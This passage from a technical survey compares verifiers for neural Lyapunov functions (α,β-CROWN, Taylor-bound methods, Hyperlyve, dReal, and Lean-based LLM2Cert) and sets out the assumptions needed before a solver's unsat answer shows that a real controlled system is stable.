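Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to check Lie derivatives, which for tanh networks involve the bell-shaped function 1 − tanh²(z), the derivative of tanh. Bounding tanh first and then its square gives loose bounds, so they derived linear bounds for the bell curve directly. Where the curve bends downward, the upper line is a tangent and the lower one joins the curve's endpoints on the interval; where it bends upward, the lower line is the tangent and the upper one joins the endpoints.

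Their verifier also avoids the repeated checks of a bisection search. It tests the decrease condition in the band between an inner level c₁ and an outer level c₂ of V. When it finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state. Boxes already verified remain valid because the new band lies inside the old one. A separate condition requires the motion to point inward wherever the band meets the edge of the domain.

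On the six two-variable benchmarks of Li and colleagues, dReal took 114 to 39,265 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds. They report a speedup of 40 to 10,000 times, although the smallest ratio in their results is about 30. For a cart-pole with four state variables, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN took 21 hours.

Li and colleagues could not fully prove the Lyapunov condition for their three six-variable systems, so they used gradient searches to look for counterexamples. For one of these systems, a drone moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours to verify the band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that trajectories starting where V ≤ 0.2 stay there, but not that they converge. For a twelve-variable drone, the searches still found violations, so the evidence consists of more than a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

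### Taylor bounds

Wei and colleagues get tighter bounds from higher derivatives. In one dimension, a second-order Taylor bound on L around the centre c of a box is

L(x) ≤ L(c) + L′(c)·(x − c) + ½·K·(x − c)²,

where K is a bound on the size of the second derivative in the box. For L = −2x² + 2x⁴ on [0.7, 0.9], K is 15.44 and the bound is −0.294. The true maximum is −0.308. Interval arithmetic gave 0.332 for this box, and the mean value form gave −0.158.

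The method needs a reliable K, which is difficult to get for an arbitrary network. Wei and colleagues derive bounds on V's second and third derivatives from the limit on how far their networks' layers can stretch distances. Their verifier evaluates boxes in batches on a GPU, whereas they describe dReal as using only function values and running only on CPUs.

The drawback is a narrower choice of networks. V must have three continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU units, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on stretching reduces what the network can represent. They consider this acceptable because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small enough constant brings it within any such limit on a bounded domain. The method can also handle bounded disturbances, proving in that case that trajectories end up near the equilibrium. They tested it on six simulated systems, including a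 cart-pole and the drone in a vertical plane.

### Enumerating linear pieces

Hyperlyve checks a ReLU candidate one linear piece at a time, so only f needs bounds.

To find the pieces, Hyperlyve starts from one and crosses each of its faces by switching the neuron whose kink forms that face. A small linear program tests whether the region on the other side has any volume. The second layer then divides each piece of the first layer separately, so many processor cores can work at once without coordinating. For a five-input network with 39,835 pieces, this took 8 seconds, compared with 350 and 1,212 seconds for two other tools. The paper's claimed speedup of over 150 times is relative to the slower tool. On three of the eight test networks, all with fewer than a thousand pieces, one of the other tools was faster.

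The earlier version of Hyperlyve, by Wayment and colleagues, checked the decrease condition by sampling and accepted only networks with one hidden layer. The November 2026 version handles deep networks and uses bound propagation instead of sampling. For each piece, it first computes a linear upper bound on g · f(x) over a box around the piece. If the bound is not negative throughout the box, a linear program finds the bound's maximum over the piece itself, which is often much smaller than the box. If that maximum is not negative either, the verifier splits the box. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that this procedure always reaches the right answer, provided the number of splits is unlimited.

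Hyperlyve cannot check tanh candidates, and it is practical only when the number of pieces is manageable. For random networks with m neurons and n inputs, the expected number of pieces grows roughly as mⁿ/n!. For the three-variable Lorenz system, whose candidate has 48 neurons, this expression gives 18,432 pieces, while Hyperlyve found 10,868.

### The November 2026 comparison

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with two dReal-based tools, Fossil and LyZNet, and with the method of Li and colleagues. Each run had an hour on a 64-core processor, plus a GPU for tools that use α,β-CROWN. The table gives average times in seconds for the runs that succeeded:

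<br>

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ system, both variables to ±10 | 2 | 11.6 | 225 | 410 | 8.3 |
| x₁x₂ system, x₁ to ±100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm, neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 |
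| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 3.1 | timeout | not run | 6.3 |
| Epidemic model | 7 | 642 | not run | not run | 13 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

<br>

The dReal-based tools handle several of the small systems, and Fossil is the fastest on the two smallest epidemic models. The two-link arm is much harder because its controller is a tanh network with four layers of 64 neurons. Hyperlyve succeeded on the arm less than seven minutes before the time limit.

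Most of these times cover both training and checking. For the arm, checking the finished candidate took only 143 of Hyperlyve's 3,194 seconds. A tool may therefore have timed out because it could not find a V, rather than because dReal could not check one. The tools also used different networks, with 5 to 10 squaring neurons in Fossil, mostly two layers of 30 neurons in LyZNet, and ReLU networks of up to three layers in Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve's own developers made the comparison and set up all the tools.

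The tools also certify different things. Fossil and Hyperlyve check the inequalities on a given domain, while LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues search for a region of attraction inside it. The inequalities by themselves do not make the whole domain a region of attraction, so the larger certified volume that Yarbrough and colleagues count as an advantage of their approach may not be a larger region of attraction. In the x₁x₂ system, for example, the trajectory from (5, 10) leaves the smaller square.

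The ten-variable epidemic model is also an easier test than its size suggests. Its variables are the infected shares of connected groups, so each lies between 0 and 1 and the origin is a corner of the domain. If the model's linear part is stable, a linear function c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ with suitable positive weights is already a Lyapunov function on that domain. Hyperlyve's ten-variable candidate has only 107 pieces, fewer than its three-layer candidates for some smaller versions of the model. The four-variable arm needed 3,010 pieces and took about forty times as long.

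A second experiment by Yarbrough and colleagues tests verification alone by giving several verifiers the same finished ReLU candidates. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a newer verifier that also runs on a GPU, timed out on the arm and on the epidemic models with seven or more variables. Hyperlyve took 143 seconds for the arm and just over 3 seconds for each of the epidemic models. On Lorenz, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds and Hyperlyve took 11.7. These results are better evidence that enumeration helps with ReLU candidates, but the experiment did not include dReal.

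### The competition benchmark

The annual competition for neural network verifiers has included a Lyapunov benchmark called LSNC-ReLU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team built. It uses a neural controller for the drone in a vertical plane, with six state variables. A small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations, so no sines or cosines remain. For each problem, the verifier must determine whether the stability condition holds in a randomly chosen band c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

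*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark had 80 problems in 2026, with time limits averaging under half a minute. By contrast, checking a single thin band for the continuous-time drone of Li and colleagues took 58 hours. The benchmark can use such short limits because its dynamics are simplified, but a proof about the replacement network applies to the real drone only if the approximation error is small enough.

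α,β-CROWN won the competition overall in both 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. dReal was not among the thirteen tools entered. The overall ranking is only weak evidence about Lyapunov problems, because it adds up scores from many benchmarks and much of the competition concerns image classifiers.

The organisers have also faced a problem much like dReal's tolerance. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small error, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct, just as unsat and δ-sat can both be correct for the same formula. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. If its output satisfies them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns points, but Ladner and colleagues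 do not use the result to penalise a tool that answered unsat.

### Where dReal is still used

Researchers still use dReal in 2026 when a system has few variables and an unusual formula. For example, the decrease condition for Liu's anchored networks contains powers of the distance to the origin, an exponential and the derivative of a tanh network, and dReal accepts all of these as ordinary expressions. By contrast, Li and colleagues had to add new operations to α,β-CROWN before it could check the Lie derivative of a tanh network efficiently.

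A verifier's speed matters less when the network is small. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, dReal took less than a second in total for each two-variable system. It needs no GPU and runs from a short Python script. A user with a two-variable system and one candidate to check may finish sooner with dReal than by setting up a faster verifier, even if the dReal run takes several minutes. This advantage quickly disappears in a training loop with hundreds of checks or with a large neural controller.

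## The assumptions between an unsat answer and a stable system

An unsat answer is a fact about a formula. To conclude from it that a real machine is stable, one needs four premises:

1. The formula is the exact negation of the theorem's conditions.
2. The machine runs the same controller that the formula describes.
3. The solver's code is correct.
4. The equations describe the physical system.

If any of these is false, the machine may be unstable even though dReal returned unsat, and nothing in dReal's output would reveal it.

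### Does the formula match the theorem?

Chang and colleagues checked the ducted fan and the two-link robot under the slightly relaxed conditions mentioned earlier. They refer readers to a website for details, but neither its main page nor the appendix explains what they relaxed. The consequences depend on which part of the constraint they changed.

If the check uses a larger excluded ball, unsat still proves the exact inequalities outside that ball. If the check instead allows a tolerance τ in the inequalities, unsat proves only that V(x) > −τ and that the Lie derivative L(x) < τ, and an unstable system can pass. For example, take dx/dt = 0.01x on [−0.5, 0.5] with V = x² and τ = 0.01. The Lie derivative is 0.02x², which is at most 0.005, so the relaxed check succeeds even though every trajectory that starts away from zero moves farther from it.

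A relaxed decrease condition still gives a guarantee for a limited time. V can rise by at most τ·T in T units of time, so in this example a trajectory that starts where V ≤ 0.15 stays where V ≤ 0.25 for at least 10 units. This guarantee is much weaker than stability, so the results for these two systems should not count as stability proofs until someone repeats the check with the exact conditions.

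The trained weights reveal another gap, because they let readers test V(0) = 0, which the falsification constraint leaves out. The *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix* lists them to four decimals, and evaluating each network at the origin gives:

<br>

| System | V(0) from the published weights |
|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.21 |
| Path following | 0.27 |
| Ducted fan | 0.007 |
| Two-link robot | 0.70 |

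<br>

Rounding to four decimals changes these values by less than 0.001, so none of the four networks meets the condition. Subtracting V(0), the remedy described earlier, would require a new positivity query.

Subtraction is not enough for the pendulum, because the published V does not have its minimum at the origin. A smooth Lyapunov function must have zero gradient there, but the published V has a slope of about 0.007 in the direction of the angle. It is slightly lower at a lean of −0.01 radians than at the origin, and that state lies inside the excluded ball, which the solver did not check. The published V therefore does not prove that the upright position is stable. The position is stable under the published controller, because the linear part of the system has two negative eigenvalues, about −3.3 and −181.

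The theorem also requires the origin to be an equilibrium. In the appendix's equations for the ducted fan, both control forces are zero at the origin and the vertical acceleration is −0.28, so the fan falls. The lift term also has the wrong sign for the published controller, so the controller would push the fan further from its target height. These are probably misprints, but readers cannot tell which equations the solver received.

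### A strict recheck of earlier tools

Cao and colleagues measured how often published methods depend on relaxed conditions. They ran five earlier pipelines, each on the systems it supports, and counted the certificates that passed under each pipeline's own rules. Those rules may allow a numerical tolerance or leave out a neighbourhood of the origin, such as a ball of radius 0.05 in one pipeline. They then rechecked the passing certificates under the exact conditions, using the same type of verifier as the original pipeline.

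<br>

| Pipeline | Systems | Passed by its own rules | Still passed under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials checked with Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| Fossil | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barrier functions, bound propagation | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning, SMT | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks, sums of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 |

<br>

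The last row counts each system once, even if several pipelines handled it. Of the eight certificates that did not pass, four got a δ-sat answer and four failed the sum-of-squares recheck.

The recheck leaves eight exact claims without a proof, but some of them may well be true. Cao and colleagues treat unclear numerical sum-of-squares results as inconclusive. A δ-sat answer is also inconclusive, since dReal may return it for any Lyapunov candidate once the domain includes the origin. The systems also include many safety problems, where the certificate is a barrier function, so 11 out of 19 is not a success rate for Lyapunov functions specifically.

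### Does the machine run the same controller?

V is usually needed only for the proof and never runs on the machine, so it doesn't matter how a robot's processor would evaluate it. The controller does run there, and any difference between the running controller and the one in the formula changes f and therefore L.

Suppose an engineer checks the pendulum controller at full precision and then installs it with gains rounded to four decimals. On the disc of radius 6, the rounding changes the torque by at most 0.0004. Because the rod is light, this changes the angular acceleration by up to 0.011, and L by up to 0.0015. An unsat answer does not show whether L is far enough below zero to stay negative after even this small change.

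A user can check whether the proof allows for rounded gains by replacing L(x) ≥ 0 in the decrease query with L(x) ≥ −m. An unsat answer then proves that L is below −m at every state searched. Here m = 0.0015 would cover the rounding. Rounding the gains first and putting the rounded values into the formula is even simpler. The remaining error comes from the machine's arithmetic. For a small controller using 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, this error is usually far smaller than the error from rounding the gains.

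Timing can matter much more than rounding. The formula assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a digital controller computes an output, holds it for a short time and then computes the next one. Consider

dx/dt = x + u, with u = −3x.

With continuous control, the system is dx/dt = −2x, and V = x² has the Lie derivative −4x². If the controller instead holds u constant for a time T, the state at the end of the interval is x·(3 − 2e^T), which is smaller in magnitude than x only if T is below ln 2, about 0.69. With a longer T, the state grows from one update to the next, even though both Lyapunov queries are unsat for the continuous equations.

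The same calculation, applied to the linear part of the published pendulum controller, gives a limit of about 11 milliseconds. Many motor controllers update faster than that, but a robot that waits for a camera image may not.

### Is the solver's code correct?

dReal rounds its upper bounds on L up and its lower bounds down, and a small example shows what could otherwise go wrong. Suppose a computer keeps three decimals and has to evaluate ⅓ + ⅓ − ⅔, which is zero. Rounding each term to the nearest value gives 0.333 + 0.333 − 0.667 = −0.001. A solver that trusted this number would discard a state where L is exactly zero, which is a real counterexample. Outward rounding gives an upper bound of 0.334 + 0.334 − 0.666 = 0.002, so the solver keeps the box.

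The method works only if the underlying libraries follow it. Gao and colleagues describe a bug they encountered while building dReal. In a version of the standard C library that came with Ubuntu 12.10, computing the sine of −2.437592 with upward rounding returned a number above 10⁵³, when the true value is about −0.65. Such a number would merely be useless as an upper bound, but as a lower bound it could make a solver discard boxes that contain solutions.

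Their remedy was the separately checked proof, which follows the box search. Each split adds a statement that the parts cover the whole box, and each discarded box adds a statement that no state in it satisfies the constraint. In the earlier cubic example, the proof for [0.1, 0.9] would rest on six discarded boxes. For one of them, [0.7, 0.8], the checker only has to confirm that −2·0.7² + 2·0.8⁴ is negative.

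The checker uses simple interval arithmetic and does not depend on how the solver found its boxes. If it cannot confirm a statement, it splits the box and calls the solver again for a more detailed proof. An error in dReal's more complicated pruning methods therefore cannot make the checker accept a false proof, although an error in the checker still could.

Gao and colleagues tested proof checking on 916 inequalities from the project to verify the proof of the Kepler conjecture. dReal returned unsat for 107 of them within five minutes each, and the checker validated 72 of those answers. It did not confirm the others, typically because their proofs were very large or needed too many further splits. The largest validated proof had more than two million lines and took 204 seconds to check, compared with 1.7 seconds for solving.

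Current users can't easily rely on this safeguard, because the command-line options in dReal's documentation for version 4.21.06.2 don't include one for writing proofs. The version number suggests a release in June 2021. The Python package index lists the same version, with two files added later for newer versions of Python. An old release is not necessarily unreliable, since many people have used it, but anyone who needs an independently checked result today has to run a second verifier or prove the condition another way.

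### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which every step of a proof must pass a small checker called the kernel. LLM2Cert, by Cao and colleagues, combines Lean with four SMT solvers, including dReal. A language model, gpt-5.6-sol, proposes a formula for V or for a barrier function, and a controller if necessary. The system tests the proposal on a few thousand sampled states, then splits it into separate conditions and sends some to the SMT solvers and others directly to Lean. If the solvers time out or return δ-sat on a condition, the language model tries to write a Lean proof of it.

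The model may write only the proof and can't change the statement being proved. The system rejects proofs that contain placeholders or assume anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply the desired property, such as stability. An ordinary dReal check doesn't include this proof, so the user has to remember conditions like V(0) = 0.

One of their examples is the condition with a cosine on which cvc5 timed out. The barrier function is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², and the goal is to show that B increases everywhere on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1. There its rate of change is

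2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)·x₂².

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most ½ in absolute value, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, so the total is at least 0.3. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt, after the first two failed because of a wrong lemma name and a mistake in applying a lemma.

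The model rarely made such repairs without Lean's error messages. The first proof had failed on 26 conditions. The model repaired one of these proofs when told only that it had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the system also sorted the errors and suggested existing lemmas.

LLM2Cert found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, including 21 of the 26 stability problems. Without Lean it managed 57, and without the SMT solvers 60. To compare the verifiers directly, Cao and colleagues then gave each of them the same 81 certificates:

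<br>

| Verifier | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers alone | 41 | 18 |
| Lean alone | 30 | 34 |
| Both | 41 | 40 |

<br>

The SMT solvers took 3.7 seconds on average for a certificate they could verify, compared with 579 seconds for Lean. Raising their time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition only increased the number of certificates they verified from 58 to 59.

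These numbers are little evidence about neural candidates, because all 81 certificates are symbolic formulas written by a language model, not trained networks. Cao and colleagues also chose certificates that the full system had already verified, which guarantees the perfect score in the last row. They prompt the model for exact fractions and for notes on how to prove the inequalities, which makes a short proof more likely. A trained tanh network has dozens of arbitrary decimals and no convenient identity to exploit, so a Lean proof for one would probably have to work box by box, like dReal's old proofs. Cao and colleagues cite recent work that checks bounds on learned controllers in Lean, so such proofs may become practical.

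LLM2Cert also depends on its SMT solvers being correct. In the full run, they settled 253 of the 296 conditions, and the system accepted their unsat answers without a separate proof. Lean removes the need to trust a solver only for the other 43.

Lean also does not check whether the statement is the right one to prove. For one of the benchmark's stability problems, the stated domain contains only states whose three coordinates are all nonnegative. Because one of the equations is dx₃/dt = −x₃ − 1.5x₂, a trajectory from (0, 1, 0) leaves this domain immediately. A proof of the Lyapunov inequalities on that domain would not establish that the origin is stable, because the domain does not contain a neighborhood of the origin.

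### Do the equations describe the system?

A model always differs somewhat from the machine. Suppose the real system follows dx/dt = f(x) + e(x), where the error e(x) is never larger than E. The real rate of change of V is then

L(x) + ∇V(x) · e(x) ≤ L(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖·E.

V therefore still decreases at x if ‖∇V(x)‖·E is smaller than −L(x), the margin at that state. dReal can check this for all errors up to E at once if the user replaces L(x) ≥ 0 in the decrease query with L(x) + E·‖∇V(x)‖ ≥ 0.

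For the cubic system dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², the gradient has size 2|x| and the margin is 2x²(1 − x²). The condition becomes

E < |x|·(1 − x²).

For |x| between 0.1 and 0.9, the right-hand side is smallest at 0.1, where it is 0.099. The check therefore tolerates any model error up to almost 0.099.

<br>

| Size of the model error E | Where V still decreases | What a constant error of this size does |
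|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | \|x\| from 0.1 to 0.9 | moves the equilibrium to 0.05 |
| 0.15 | \|x\| from 0.154 to 0.9 | moves the equilibrium to 0.154 |
| 0.2 | \|x\| from 0.209 to 0.879 | also lets trajectories from 0.9 escape |

<br>

Even the smallest of these errors stops the state from converging to zero, because zero is no longer an equilibrium. The robust query proves only that the state ends up close to zero. Convergence to zero requires an error that vanishes there. If the error is at most κ·|x|, the condition becomes κ < 1 − x², which holds on the whole domain for κ below 0.19. A wrongly measured coefficient produces an error of this kind. In dx/dt = −a·x + x³, for example, the real value of a may be up to 19% lower than the assumed value of 1.

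Some differences between the equations and the real system are too large to treat as a small error. At a lean of one radian, the published pendulum controller applies a torque of 23 newton-metres, about 31 times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the rod. At the edge of the disc of radius 6, the torque can reach 145 newton-metres. A real motor reaches its limit long before that, and beyond that limit the equations are wrong. Engineers should therefore include the limit in f or prove that the controller stays within it. Cao and colleagues do the latter, treating the limit as one more condition. In their cosine example, the control inputs may not exceed 1, and the proposed formulas never exceed ½.

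One reviewer of the paper by Chang and colleagues pointed out that it does not address unknown dynamics, as with a real robot, or non-smooth dynamics, as in legged walking. Another reviewer would have liked to see a test on a physical system. Chang and colleagues replied that they could add an evaluation on wheeled robots.

When no equations are available, engineers can train a second network on measurements of f and use it in the formula. The robust query then needs a bound on how far this network is from the real f, including at states that nobody measured. Suppose the network's error is at most α at the measured states, every state lies within a distance d of a measured one, and f and the network have Lipschitz constants K and K′. The error is then at most

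E = α + (K + K′)·d

everywhere. In the cubic example, K is 1.43 on [−0.9, 0.9]. With measurements every 0.02, d is 0.01. If α is 0.01 and K′ is 1.5, E comes to about 0.039, which is small enough for the robust query to succeed.

This approach has the same drawbacks as the covering methods described earlier. The number of measurements it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the measurements alone cannot determine K. K has to come from knowledge of the physics, such as a limit on the forces involved.
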